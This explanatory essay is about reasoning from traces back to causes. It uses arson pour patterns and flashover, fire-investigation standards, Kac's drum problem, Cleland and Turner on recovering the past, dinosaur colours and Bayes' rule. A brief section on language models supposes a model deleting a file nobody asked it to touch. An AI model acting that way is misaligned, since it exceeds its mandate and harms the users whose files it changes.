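# Inferring causes from effects that many causes can produce: arson pour patterns and the reasons behind AI outputs

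## Reading causes from what is left behind: burnt rooms and language models

Fire investigators work out where a fire began, what started it and how it spread. They usually did not see the fire, so they have to reason from its effects back to its causes. One common effect that is hard to interpret is an irregular patch of deep charring on a floor, with curved edges like those of a puddle. Somebody could have poured petrol across the floor and lit it, or a cigarette could have set a sofa alight and started a fire that spread to the whole room, including the floor. The investigator has to say whether the fire was a crime or an accident.

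The charred patch is a trace, an observable effect from which someone tries to infer an earlier or hidden cause. How much it helps identify the cause depends on what an ordinary fire, without petrol, does to a floor.

### How a fire takes over a room

When most solids burn, heat first breaks them down and releases flammable gases, a process called pyrolysis. The flame is those gases burning as they mix with oxygen. The Royal Society's *Fire investigation* (2023), a primer for judges, explains that a flame continues only if it returns enough heat to the fuel to release more gas. That heat can travel through a solid by conduction, in moving gas by convection, or across open space by radiation.

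The primer's example is a fire in a wastepaper bin. Hot gas and smoke rise from the bin in a column called the plume, which draws in cooler air at its base. Outdoors the plume would keep rising. In a room it hits the ceiling, spreads sideways until it reaches the walls, and then thickens downwards into a hot layer called the upper layer. Air near the floor is still close to its normal temperature. If the fire goes out at this point, it may leave a mark that is fairly easy to read, such as a V or U shape on the wall beside the first thing that burned.

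If the fire keeps growing, the upper layer becomes deeper and hotter, and radiation replaces convection as the main way heat moves about the room. Radiation travels in every direction, including down. According to *Report on the Peer Review of the Expert Testimony*, by Carpenter, Churchward and colleagues, an upper layer at about 1,100 to 1,200 °F (roughly 590 to 650 °C) radiates about 20 kilowatts onto each square metre of the things below it. The Innocence Project, a US group working on wrongful convictions, commissioned the review panel that wrote the report.

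A 36-kilowatt furnace will keep a whole building comfortable on a cold winter day (Lentini, 2020, *A Model for Confronting Fire Investigation Errors*). At 20 kilowatts per square metre, a floor measuring three metres by three metres receives 180 kilowatts, five times the output of that furnace.

This is enough to ignite every exposed surface in the room that catches fire easily, a transition called flashover. The fire, until then dominated by the first item to burn, now involves everything combustible in the room. Fire scientists still argue over the exact definition, as the Royal Society acknowledges, but they generally agree that flashover is a rapid change to a fire that involves the whole room. Some fires never reach flashover because they run short of fuel or air, and then burn slowly or die down.

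Flashover can also come quickly without any petrol. OSAC's *Strengthening Fire and Explosion Investigation in the United States* (2021), a strategic plan from a US body that promotes forensic standards, reports that modern upholstered furniture with polyurethane or polyester filling can engulf a room in less than five minutes. Older cotton and wood furnishings burn much less intensely. An investigator who learned from fires in older furniture could easily judge a fire suspicious because it spread fast.

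A young fire is fuel-controlled, meaning that its size depends on how much fuel surface is alight. After flashover, the hot surfaces give off more gas than the available air can burn, so the fire becomes ventilation-controlled and its size depends on how fast air comes in through doors and windows. Flames are fiercest where the gas meets incoming oxygen, and some of the gas leaves the room unburnt and catches fire in the doorway or outside the window.

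The heaviest damage may therefore lie near an opening, well away from where the fire began. *Fire Patterns Based on Oxygen Availability*, a December 2025 project description from the US fire research institute FSRI, warns that these patterns created by ventilation can mislead investigators. It also calls the existing guidance vague, because that guidance tells investigators to expect damage "proximate" to or "remote" from an opening without saying how the oxygen is distributed. The institute has been measuring oxygen at 28 points in burning test rooms to fill that gap.

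### Why a floor can char with no liquid on it

In a small fire, rising heat should damage the ceiling more than the floor, so a badly burnt floor is reason to suspect an accelerant. This inference fails after flashover, when flames fill the room and, as Carpenter and colleagues explain, the floor is for practical purposes as hot as the ceiling.

The floor may then be damaged more than the walls and ceiling, because it is often the better fuel. Walls and ceilings in many houses are gypsum wallboard, which contains chemically bound water. Heat has to drive that water off before the board fails, so the board can last for tens of minutes in a fully involved room. Carpet, padding, floor tile and wood have no comparable protection and ignite easily under the same conditions. One would therefore expect a charred floor beneath a fairly sound ceiling in such a room, however the fire started.

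This explains why a floor burns, but not why it burns in patches with curved edges. Several ordinary processes can produce such patches. Air from a doorway feeds the flames along its path. Furniture alters the flow of heat and flame around it, and burning curtains fall and keep burning on the floor. Synthetic carpet melts and shrinks back from the heat, and the Royal Society notes that the resulting outline may resemble a place where liquid pooled and burned. Polyurethane foam can melt, drip from a bed or sofa and form a small pool of burning liquid that nobody poured. Experimenters have since produced irregular floor marks in test rooms without adding petrol.

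### The vocabulary of fire investigation

Investigators separate a fire's origin from its cause. The origin is the place where the fire started, which they may be able to narrow down to an electrical socket or, after severe damage, only to a room. Fire Engineering's *Fire Investigation Basics* describes the cause as how a capable source of ignition and the first material to burn came together. Investigators look for the origin first, because if they search the wrong corner, they will generally pick out the wrong heater or cable as well.

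Investigators find a fire's origin by interpreting damage, and a single piece of damage usually has several possible explanations. The Royal Society gives the example of a sofa with one end more burnt than the other. The more burnt end may have been nearer the origin or nearer a source of air. Firefighters may have put more water on the other end, or a separate fire may have started at the more burnt end. The investigator is supposed to list these explanations and test each against everything else at the scene, including witness accounts.

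OSAC's *Incendiary Fire*, following the standard US guide, defines an incendiary fire as one that somebody lights intentionally in a place or circumstances where there should be no fire. Arson is the corresponding crime. The definition depends on intention, which produces no distinctive burn mark.

An ignitable liquid is any liquid that can fuel a fire, such as petrol. OSAC's *Ignitable Liquid* extends the term to the liquid phase of any material that can melt and burn, which would seem to include the melted foam under a sofa. "Accelerant" is a narrower term. According to ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, a substance is an accelerant because of how it is used, not because of its chemical structure. Someone must have used it deliberately to start the fire or to make it grow or spread faster. Petrol leaking from a lawnmower is therefore an ignitable liquid but not an accelerant, and a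 witness who says there was accelerant on a floor is also claiming that someone used it deliberately.

An indicator is a trace that investigators learned to treat as a sign of arson. Indicators included large shiny blisters on charred wood, fine cracking in window glass, collapsed furniture springs and chipped concrete. The most important indicator on floors was the pour pattern, an irregular burn mark that investigators read as the outline of a burning ignitable liquid.

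Experienced investigators taught these readings to new ones, largely without experiments to test them. In 1977 a survey for the US Law Enforcement Assistance Administration listed the indicators in common use and found that they had "received little or no scientific testing". It recommended experiments and then a handbook based on the results. The National Bureau of Standards published the handbook in 1980, but the experiments had not taken place. The book repeated many of the untested claims, including the claim that extensive damage to a large area of floor may point to accelerants.

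The training helped such beliefs persist. Carpenter and colleagues, most of whom say they were once misinformed in the same way, describe weekend seminars built around demonstration fires. Instructors typically lit these with a flammable liquid and did not let them burn beyond flashover. Trainees saw the marks that followed a pour but had no chance to see how a fire involving the whole room marks a floor without one.

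The main corrective was NFPA 921, the *Guide for Fire and Explosion Investigations* of the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards organisation. Recognising that fire investigations were unreliable, the association set up a committee in 1985 and issued the first edition in 1992. Under the guide, investigators should follow the scientific method by collecting data, forming hypotheses about origin and cause, and testing them against all the evidence. Many practitioners resisted it through most of the 1990s. The International Association of Arson Investigators, the profession's own body, argued in a court brief that fire investigation was "less scientific" than the kinds of evidence judges had begun to screen for reliability, but it endorsed the guide in 2000.

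Lentini, who sat on the guide's committee for 20 years, notes that its wording changed slightly in that period. The early editions called fire investigation a matter of "both art and science", while the 2001 edition omitted art and referred to skill, technology, knowledge and science. OSAC observes that courts increasingly treat NFPA 921 as the standard of care, although it is a guide and not a statute. The current edition, NFPA's *Guide for Fire and Explosion Investigations* (2023), is dated 2024, and OSAC lists a revision in progress.

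### Deciding whether there was a crime

In an arson trial, the prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that somebody set the fire, whereas in a bank robbery trial the robbery itself is seldom in dispute and the question is who did it. Carpenter and colleagues note that proof that a fire was set usually rests on an expert's interpretation of what the fire left behind.

Once a jury accepts that somebody set a fire, it may have little doubt about who did it, because few people had the opportunity. The panel conceded that if anyone set the 1991 house fire for which Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham in 2004, Willingham most likely did. Wrongly finding arson is worse than identifying the wrong arsonist, because it can lead to a conviction for a crime that never happened, with no real culprit to find later. Defence lawyers have not always guarded against this mistake, since they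 are used to contesting identity and often accept the finding of arson.

Such findings are common. Lentini, who also chaired the Innocence Project panel, cites NFPA figures of about 387,000 fires in US residential buildings in 2018, of which investigators declared about 25,500, or one in fifteen, incendiary. He calculates that an error rate of only 5 percent would mean some 1,250 false findings a year, and he considers 5 percent "wildly optimistic". He assumes that rate to illustrate the calculation, and his belief that the true rate is higher comes from his own casework, much of it presumably on disputed fires. The number of incendiary findings is more certain, and it is large enough for even a modest error rate to matter.

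### Language models

People also reason from effects to causes when they ask why an artificial intelligence system did something. A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next, and then train it further to respond usefully to requests. It generates an answer piece by piece, and many models also write out reasoning before or alongside the answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Developers can also connect a model to tools, which are programs that carry out its written commands to search the web, run code, change files or send messages. Someone may then want to know why a model advised against a loan, or why it deleted a file that nobody had asked it to touch. They can examine the answer, the chain of thought if there is one, the log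 of actions and, if they have access to the model's workings, the numerical activity inside it. They try to infer the model's reasons from these traces, meaning the factors that led it to produce that output and not another.

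## When different causes leave the same effect

An effect identifies its cause only if no other cause could have produced it. If a burning sofa and a splash of petrol can leave marks on a floor that look the same, examining a mark more closely helps only if the two kinds differ in some detail. The same is true of any trace, and the condition can be stated precisely with a little mathematics.

### Many causes, one effect

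If each cause c in a set C of possible causes leads to exactly one effect, f(c), then f is a function. The function is many-to-one if at least two different causes, c₁ and c₂, share an effect, so that f(c₁) = f(c₂). If no two causes share an effect, the function is one-to-one, and anyone who knows f and observes the effect can work out the cause.

The compatible set for an observed effect e is the set of causes that could have produced it, {c in C : f(c) = e}. Mathematicians call this the preimage of e. Suppose there are only three possible causes: somebody pours petrol on a floor and lights it, a sofa fire grows to flashover, or a fire in a wastepaper bin goes out by itself. If the petrol and sofa fires each char the floor and the bin fire leaves it unmarked, the compatible set has two members for a charred floor and one for an unmarked floor. So even when f is many-to-one, we can still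 firmly infer the cause from some effects.

The size of the compatible set depends on which causes are listed in C and how finely the investigator describes the effect. A cause missing from C cannot appear in the compatible set, however likely it was. On the toy list, "charred floor" fits two causes, but "charred floor with petrol in the boards" fits only one. A second trace also narrows the set, because the true cause must be compatible with both traces.

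Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, it may be impossible to infer a cause from its effect. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and so knew the past as well as the future. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that to infer the past, this intellect would need laws that are one-to-one as well as deterministic. If two past states lead to the same present state, even perfect knowledge of the present is not enough to tell which one occurred.

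Most everyday causes do not determine a single effect. Petrol burns differently on carpet than on concrete, and an open window also changes how it burns. For such causes, a probability for each effect replaces f(c), and the compatible set contains every cause that gives e a probability above zero. That set may be too large to be useful, in which case the investigator needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable e is under one cause than under another.

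### The missing premise

Someone might argue as follows. If somebody pours petrol on a floor and lights it, the floor chars in irregular patches. This floor has charred in irregular patches. Therefore somebody poured petrol on it.

The argument "if A then B; B; therefore A" is invalid. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent, the consequent being the part after "then". Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because the first premise does not exclude other causes of B. That premise does allow one to infer B from A, and the absence of A from the absence of B. If pouring and lighting petrol really did char every floor in patches, an unmarked floor would rule out a pour, but a marked floor would not establish one without more information.

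One added premise repairs the argument: nothing but A produces B. The compatible set of B then contains A alone, and the conclusion follows.

Lighting petrol on a few floors can support the original premise, "if A then B". Supporting the added premise, "nothing but A produces B", requires looking for B where A is absent, for example by burning many furnished rooms without petrol. A single matching mark in one of those rooms would refute it. The demonstration fires at arson seminars could therefore give trainees evidence only for the original premise.

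It is often enough to show that, of the causes that could have operated in this room, only A produces B. An investigator might support this narrower premise by showing that the room had no foam furniture or synthetic carpet. The premise is easier to defend than the general claim that only A ever produces B, but it is only as reliable as the investigator's list of possible causes.

People can make the error without noticing, because a cause inferred from an effect also seems to explain it. *Fake Causality*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from burning things. When a flame went out in a closed container, they explained that the air had become saturated with phlogiston, although their theory had not led them to predict that the flame would go out. The essay traces the mistake to double counting: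 the observation makes the cause seem more likely, the cause then seems to predict the observation, and this apparent success makes the cause seem more likely still. An investigator who infers petrol from a burn mark, and then cites the petrol as a good explanation of the mark, still has only one piece of evidence.

### A puddle

In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Taleb asks readers to picture the puddle that an ice cube will leave as it melts on a floor, which is fairly easy. He then asks them to start from a puddle and picture the ice cube. Cubes of many shapes would leave the same puddle, and the water might have come from a spilled glass instead.

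This example involves two uncertainties. We may not know what kind of cause produced the puddle, ice or a spill, or we may know it was ice but not know the details, such as the shape of the cube. In an arson case, whether there was a crime depends on the kind of cause. One uncertainty may be easier to resolve than the other. An empty glass beside the puddle would make a spill much more likely, but the shape of a melted cube may be impossible to recover.

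Some facts about the ice cube can still be recovered. If the water did come from a cube, and little has evaporated, the amount of water gives the cube's weight. Dervis Can Vural, a physicist at Notre Dame, makes a similar point about a sugar cube in a cup of water. It is easy to predict how the concentration of sugar will change if you know the cube's shape, but very hard to work out the shape from the sweet water alone. The total amount of sugar is still easy to measure.

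### A drum

In 1966 the mathematician Mark Kac published an article called "Can One Hear the Shape of a Drum?" An ideal drum is a flat membrane held still along its edge, and the shape of the edge determines the frequencies at which the membrane can vibrate. Each frequency is proportional to the square root of a number λ for which the equation −Δu = λu has a solution u that is zero along the edge but not everywhere. Here u is the height of the membrane at each point, and Δ measures how sharply the membrane curves. Kac asked whether two different shapes can produce the same list of frequencies, counting shapes as the same if one can be moved or turned over to fit on the other.

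A listener with the full list can recover some of the drum's features. Hermann Weyl proved in 1911 that the number of values of λ below a high limit L is approximately L multiplied by the drum's area and divided by 4π, so the list determines the area. It also determines the perimeter. A circle encloses more area than any other shape with the same perimeter, so the listener can identify a circular drum with certainty.

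In 1992 Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert showed that the answer to Kac's question is no by constructing two different eight-sided drums with exactly the same frequencies. Each consists of seven copies of one triangle, joined in a different arrangement. Pierre Bérard found a simple way to check the result. Any vibration of one drum can be cut along the edges of the triangles, and adding and subtracting the pieces according to a fixed recipe gives a vibration of the other drum at the same frequency. A similar recipe works in the opposite direction.

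The drum is a stronger case than the puddle because better measurement could not help. Even with an infinite list of exact frequencies, the listener cannot choose between the two shapes without other evidence, such as a glance at the drum, or a shorter list of candidates. If the drum is known to be either a square or one of the eight-sided shapes, for example, the frequencies are enough to tell which kind it is. Steve Zelditch later proved that the frequencies determine the shape within a large class of smooth, symmetrical drums.

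### A wet pavement

Scientists often have only correlations to work from, and different causal arrangements can imply exactly the same correlations. *Fake Causality* gives an example in which rain makes a pavement wet and the wetness makes it slippery. Learning that the pavement is slippery gives someone reason to think it rained, but it adds no evidence of rain if they already know the pavement is wet.

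A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. With the three variables labeled X, Y and Z, the pavement example is a chain, X → Y → Z. The reversed chain, X ← Y ← Z, and the fork, X ← Y → Z, are different claims about the world. If the relations are linear, and the correlation is 0.8 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, all three graphs imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between X and Z, and none once Y is held fixed. Any set of correlations that fits one of these graphs fits the other two equally well, however much data a researcher collects. Correlations do rule out some arrangements. If X and Z were independent causes of Y, they would be uncorrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same value of Y.

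To separate the remaining three graphs, a researcher has to intervene, which means changing one factor on purpose to see whether the effect changes. The researcher holds the effect's other causes fixed, but not the steps through which the changed factor influences the effect. Setting Y directly disconnects it from its usual causes. For example, hosing down a dry pavement makes it slippery but does not make it rain. Changing Y changes only Z in the chain, only X in the reversed chain, and both in the fork, so one intervention on Y is enough to tell the three graphs apart.

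Laboratory scientists routinely test a suspected cause by repeating it while varying everything else, then removing it while keeping everything else the same, as the philosopher Carol Cleland describes in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002). For example, the chemist Tom Cech found the products of a catalysed reaction in a solution that contained RNA and supposedly no protein. Either some protein had got in or, contrary to Cech's expectations, RNA could act as a catalyst. Cech controlled for hidden protein and took the RNA away to see whether the products still appeared.

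In 1976, the Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for life. When one lander added a radioactive nutrient to the soil, radioactive carbon dioxide came off, as it would from soil containing microbes. Heating a sample to 160 °C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also suggested life. But a second dose of nutrient several days later released no new burst of gas. Most scientists concluded that an oxidising chemical was responsible, while two of the original investigators continued to believe they had found microbes. The designers had fixed the experiments in advance, so nobody could run the further ones needed to settle the question.

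Researchers can't intervene on a fire that has already happened, only on new events of the same kind. Cleland's *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* discusses archaeologists who compared the marks dogs leave when gnawing bones with those people leave when butchering animals with primitive tools. Work like this tests the premise that only one cause produces a given effect. It can show which features of an old bone deserve attention, but not what happened to that particular bone.

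### Four similar ideas

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the available evidence is not enough to choose between it and its rivals. This may be because the relation between causes and effects is many-to-one, or because researchers have not yet collected the evidence that would separate the theories. Equifinality, a term from systems theory that archaeologists and earth scientists also use, means that a system can reach the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. It is a many-to-one relation between histories and outcomes.

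Multiple realizability is the claim, in the philosophy of mind, that different physical states could each amount to the same mental state, so that a human and an octopus could both be in pain although their nervous systems differ. On this view, the pain consists of the physical state rather than being a later effect of it. Overdetermination means that one event has two or more causes that all occur, each sufficient to produce it, as when two bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. In a many-to-one relation, several causes could have produced the effect, but perhaps only one of them happened.

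### The argument that the past leaves enough traces

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) gave a reason to think that much of the past can be known even if many-to-one relations are common. He applied the idea of overdetermination backwards in time. Lewis defined a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, guarantees the fact. A fact is overdetermined at some time if it has two or more essentially different determinants at that time.

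Earlier events seldom overdetermine later ones, which is why philosophers keep returning to the two bullets. Lewis suggested that later events overdetermine earlier ones on a vast scale. He used Karl Popper's example of a wave spreading from a point. A stone dropped into a pond makes one disturbance, but afterwards any small stretch of ripple is enough to locate where the stone went in, so hiding the event would require smoothing the entire surface.

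Lewis was trying to explain why the future seems to depend on the present while the past does not. His explanation only required the traces to exist, but a detective also has to be able to read them. Lewis accepted that most traces are so small, scattered or complicated "that no human detective could ever read them", and that the asymmetry might hold only in our part of the universe.

Cleland argues that an event in one place usually has many separate effects. A burglar leaves footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and has to remove each of them individually. A small selection of these effects is normally enough to infer the event, just as a few pieces of glass are enough to conclude that a window broke. Many different selections would do, so the event can still be inferred after most of its traces have gone. Investigators who compare rival hypotheses therefore have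 a good chance of finding what Cleland calls a "smoking gun", a trace or group of traces that makes one of the available hypotheses the best explanation of everything observed so far.

Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980 the proposed causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Luis and Walter Alvarez then found iridium at ten parts per billion, against a normal level of about 0.3, in the thin layer of rock that marks the end of the Cretaceous period. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put so much there. In 1984 geologists reported extensive deposits of shocked quartz in the same layer, and others soon established that volcanoes do not produce quartz of that sort. On Earth it occurs only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions, so an asteroid was the only proposed cause left. Geologists later found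 a crater of the right age and size at Chicxulub in Mexico, but most were already convinced.

The evidence was also redundant, as we would expect from Lewis's argument. The layer contains glass droplets from molten rock, carbon molecules with gases from outer space trapped inside them, and soot at tens of thousands of times the usual level. Cleland argues that the case for an impact would be excellent even without the iridium. But palaeontologists accepted that the impact killed the dinosaurs only after detailed work on other fossils, especially the shellfish called ammonites, showed that the extinctions were rapid and worldwide.

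The weakest step is the claim that a few traces are enough. Lewis's determinants guarantee that the past event happened, but no investigator has a list of traces and laws complete enough to provide that guarantee, and Cleland allows that the support may be only probabilistic. The inference also depends on knowing what else could have left the traces. Shocked quartz was decisive because geologists had checked whether volcanoes make it.

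A Martian meteorite found in Antarctica in 1984 contains tiny magnetite crystals, about a quarter of which are very pure and six-sided in cross-section. Some bacteria on Earth make crystals just like these, and when Cleland wrote in 2002, scientists knew of no non-living process that did. A team from the Johnson Space Center called the crystals a smoking gun for ancient life on Mars. Most other scientists were not persuaded, because an unknown non-living process might still explain the crystals, and years of careful study had not produced a second trace that was as hard to explain without life.

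### How processes destroy information

The philosopher Derek Turner doubted that having many traces at the time of an event gives us much reason for optimism about knowing it later. Traces decay, and many processes lead to the same result from different starting points. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) repeats Elliott Sober's illustration of a ball released from the rim of a bowl. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the rim it started.

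Sober and Steel analyse such losses with two theorems. They use mutual information to measure how much the present reveals about the past. This is the average amount one learns about one variable by observing another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The first theorem applies to a system with a finite number of states if the probabilities of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, the system does not cycle in a fixed rhythm, and its next state depends only on its present one. The mutual information between the past and present of such a system falls towards zero exponentially fast as the time between them grows.

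The simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, that has a probability of 0.1 of flipping at each step. Suppose that both starting states are equally likely and that an observer sees the present state without error. The best guess is that the system started in the state it is in now. Let q be the probability that this guess is right. After one more step the guess is right if it was right before and the system did not flip, or if it was wrong before and the system did flip. The new probability is therefore 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which equals 0.1 + 0.8q. At each step, the amount by which q exceeds one half shrinks to 0.8 of its previous size. After n steps,

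q = ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ.

| Steps | Best guess is right | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 |

One bit of information would settle the question. After ten steps, the observer's guess is hardly better than a coin toss, even though the observation is accurate.

This calculation assumes a single trace, but Cleland's argument relies on many. Suppose the starting state was copied into 101 separate records, each of which could then flip independently at each of ten steps. Any one record is right 55 percent of the time, but the majority of the 101 is right about 86 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Additional records can make up for a great deal of decay, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of steps. After 20 steps, the majority of even 1,001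 records is right only about 64 percent of the time.

The records must also be independent. The second theorem, the data processing inequality, is that if D affects E only through P, observing E cannot give more information about D than observing P would. If all 101 records are copies of one record made at step 5, they cannot raise the observer's accuracy above the 66 percent that record allows. Flashover may limit evidence of where a fire began in the same way.

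Sober and Steel do not conclude that the past is lost, and two of their results support Cleland. The first is that if each lineage splits often enough, the growing number of descendants offsets the decay in each one. They cite a mathematical result that gives the exact rate of splitting required in a symmetrical two-state system. With a flip probability of 0.1, each record must leave on average more than 1/0.8², or about 1.56, records at the next step, so if every record is copied twice at each step, some information about the start survives forever.

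The second result concerns systems that get stuck. Imagine a population of fixed size in which each individual has trait A or trait B. At each step, chance alone decides which individual reproduces and which one dies, and no mutations occur. Eventually everyone has the same trait, and the population stays that way. The probability that everyone now has A is ten times as high if 50 individuals originally had A as it is if only 5 did. This remains true however much time passes.

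Natural selection changes the ratio. Sober and Steel give it as (1 − cⁱ)/(1 − cʲ), where i and j are the two starting numbers and c is below 1 when selection favours A and above 1 when it works against A. For starting numbers of 50 and 5, the ratio is 10 without selection, about 2.4 when c is 0.9, and about 280 when c is 1/0.9. A helpful trait would probably have taken over from either start, so its success is weak evidence of where it started, but a harmful trait would have needed a large head start.

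Charles Darwin used the same reasoning about how species are related. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help any animal that swims, so the resemblance is weak evidence that both inherited fins from a common ancestor. A shared feature that is useless or harmful is much better evidence, because it is unlikely to have evolved twice.

### The colours of dinosaurs

In 2005 and 2007 Turner gave dinosaur colours as an example of something scientists would probably never discover. The example seemed to meet Turner's four conditions for a lasting tie between hypotheses: the hypotheses were incompatible, the existing evidence supported them equally, none was simpler or explained more than the others, and what scientists knew about fossils gave some reason to think that no later evidence would separate them.

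In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues reported that a fossil feather still contained melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment. Lius explains in *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* that melanosomes in the feathers of living birds tend to be sausage-shaped when they hold mostly black pigment and round when they hold mostly reddish pigment. Two teams applied this pattern to dinosaurs in 2010. One concluded that *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail, and the other that *Anchiornis* was mostly grey, with black and white wings and a reddish-brown crest.

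Cleland regards the discovery as a good answer to Turner. Natural processes may make information unreadable without destroying it, and better instruments may later recover it. The Chicxulub crater, for example, lies under a kilometre of younger rock, but geophysicists detected it from the air through a circular disturbance in gravity. Cleland concludes that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun for any hypothesis about the past. That claim is much weaker than saying they will usually find one, and a few striking successes do not show how often scientists succeed.

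Turner concedes the bet and makes this last objection, which applies equally to pessimists who collect failures. Turner adds that each success raises more detailed questions, such as what colour young *Sinosauropteryx* were, or how the feathers looked to other dinosaurs, which could probably see ultraviolet light. Some questions still look hopeless. Scientists will probably never learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive just before the asteroid struck, because only a tiny proportion of any species fossilises. Turner's failed prediction would have been correct if it had been limited to the methods available in 2005, but it also covered future methods.

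The colours are also less certain than this exchange suggests. UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *New Research Revises Conventions for Deciphering Color in Dinosaurs* (2014) reports that the melanosomes of *Sinosauropteryx* do not show whether the animal was brown, blackish or grey. Feathers like those of modern birds allow better estimates, but even there, grey and some shades of blue both come from long, wide melanosomes. Heat and pressure also change the shape of melanosomes, as Maria McNamara found by subjecting modern feathers to both.

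According to Lius, a 2019 study in which Vinther took part found that melanosome shape predicted feather colour with 62 percent accuracy. McNamara contrasts this with the 95 percent confidence that scientists normally require. The two figures measure different things, since the first is the share of correct predictions and the second is a threshold for statistical tests. With several colours to choose from, 62 percent could be far better than guessing, but it is too low to settle the colour of a single feather. Vinther replies that the method works well for black and reddish-brown and poorly for the shades in between. The fossils preserve some information about colour, and how much depends on the feather and the colours one is trying to tell apart.

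### When each side is right

Turner seems right that general arguments cannot settle how much of the past is recoverable, but the examples indicate what to look for in a particular case. Cleland's optimism is best justified when an event was large, scattered independent traces widely, and left them in materials that change slowly. It also helps if the question is broad and the rival answers predict different traces. The asteroid meets all these conditions, at least for the question of whether there was an impact.

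Turner's pessimism is more reasonable when the system settles into the same state from almost any start, when all the evidence passed through one bottleneck, or when the rival explanations differ only in details that left no trace in any material. How much a trace has changed matters more than its age. A crater can last 65 million years, while a fire can destroy the evidence of how it started in minutes. If the two-state system flipped with a probability of 0.001 at each step instead of 0.1, the best guess after ten steps would still be right 99 percent of the time.

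Evidence may also survive but be useless because nobody knows what else could have produced it. Experiments can help show what else could char a floor in the same way. An investigator can also look for evidence that the fire did not alter, such as a petrol receipt or a neighbour's video of the first flames.

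## How much a trace should change one's mind

A trace that fits several causes can still make one of them more probable than it was before. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule

Let H be the hypothesis that somebody poured an ignitable liquid on the floor, and not-H the hypothesis that nobody did. Let E be the trace, an irregular burn mark. The prior, P(H), is the probability an investigator gives H before considering the mark, based on everything else known about the case. P(E | H) is the probability of finding the mark if H is true. The investigator wants to know the posterior, P(H | E), which is the probability of H given that the mark was found.

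The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). The same goes for not-H. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H removes P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80 percent is the same as odds of 4 to 1. In terms of odds, the rule is posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio, where the likelihood ratio is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). A ratio above 1 raises the odds of H, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the mark looks.

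Suppose poured petrol leaves the mark nine times in ten. An investigator can't infer anything about a particular floor from that rate alone. The investigator also needs to know how often fires without poured liquid leave the same mark, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates.

### The floor mark in numbers

Suppose an investigator puts the probability of a pour at 50 percent before seeing the mark, knows that 90 percent of poured-liquid fires leave it, and thinks that only 1 percent of other fully involved fires do. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so the probability of a pour rises to 99 percent. If 80 percent of those other fires leave the mark, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, and the probability rises to only 53 percent. Two investigators who agree on how often poured petrol leaves the mark could therefore end up 46 percentage points apart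 about the same floor because they disagree on how often other fires leave it.

With the 90 percent figure unchanged, the probability of a pour after finding the mark would be:

| Prior | If 1% of other fires leave the mark | If 10% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 32% | 6% |
| 20% | 96% | 69% | 22% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% | 53% |

In the last column, an unmarked floor would be more informative than a marked one. Poured-liquid fires do not leave the mark 10 percent of the time and other fires 20 percent of the time, so an unmarked floor would halve the odds of a pour, while a marked floor would raise them by only an eighth.

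The probability of the trace if the fire was accidental also depends on what else the investigator knows. If firefighters put the fire out while it was still confined to a sofa, few accidents could explain a charred patch on the far side of the room, and 1 percent might be about right. If the room reached flashover, 80 percent might be closer. An investigator who can't tell whether it did has to take an average. If half of comparable accidental fires reach flashover, the average is about 40 percent, and the likelihood ratio is a little over 2.

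When people judge which of two causes produced a trace, they tend not to ask how often the less obvious cause would produce it. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) describes experiments in which the psychologists Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff asked how likely it was that a man was a professor and not a business executive, given that he belonged to the Bears Club. Most participants wanted to know what percentage of professors were Bears, but only half asked about the percentage of executives. When the researchers supplied both figures, most people used both and adjusted their beliefs in the right direction. Trainees at the arson seminars had, in effect, only the first kind of information, because they saw what floors looked like after a pour but not after other fires.

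### Why the prior is hard to find

A prior probability of arson based on records of past fires depends on which fires are counted. Claims Journal (2012), reporting US Fire Administration figures, puts intentional fires at 5 percent of residential building fires from 2008 to 2010. For nonresidential buildings in 2024, the US Fire Administration gives 11.6 percent. Carpenter and colleagues report that the Texas State Fire Marshal's Office attributed an average of 50 percent of the fires it investigated between 1980 and 2005 to arson, but they note that such offices are often not asked to investigate plainly accidental fires.

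Some investigators start out much more confident that a fire was arson. Manuel Vasquez, a deputy in the Texas office, told a jury that "most all" of the 1,200 to 1,500 fires he had investigated were arson. Someone who starts out 95 percent sure of arson will be slightly surer after seeing a mark that is only very weak evidence for it, and may credit the mark for their confidence.

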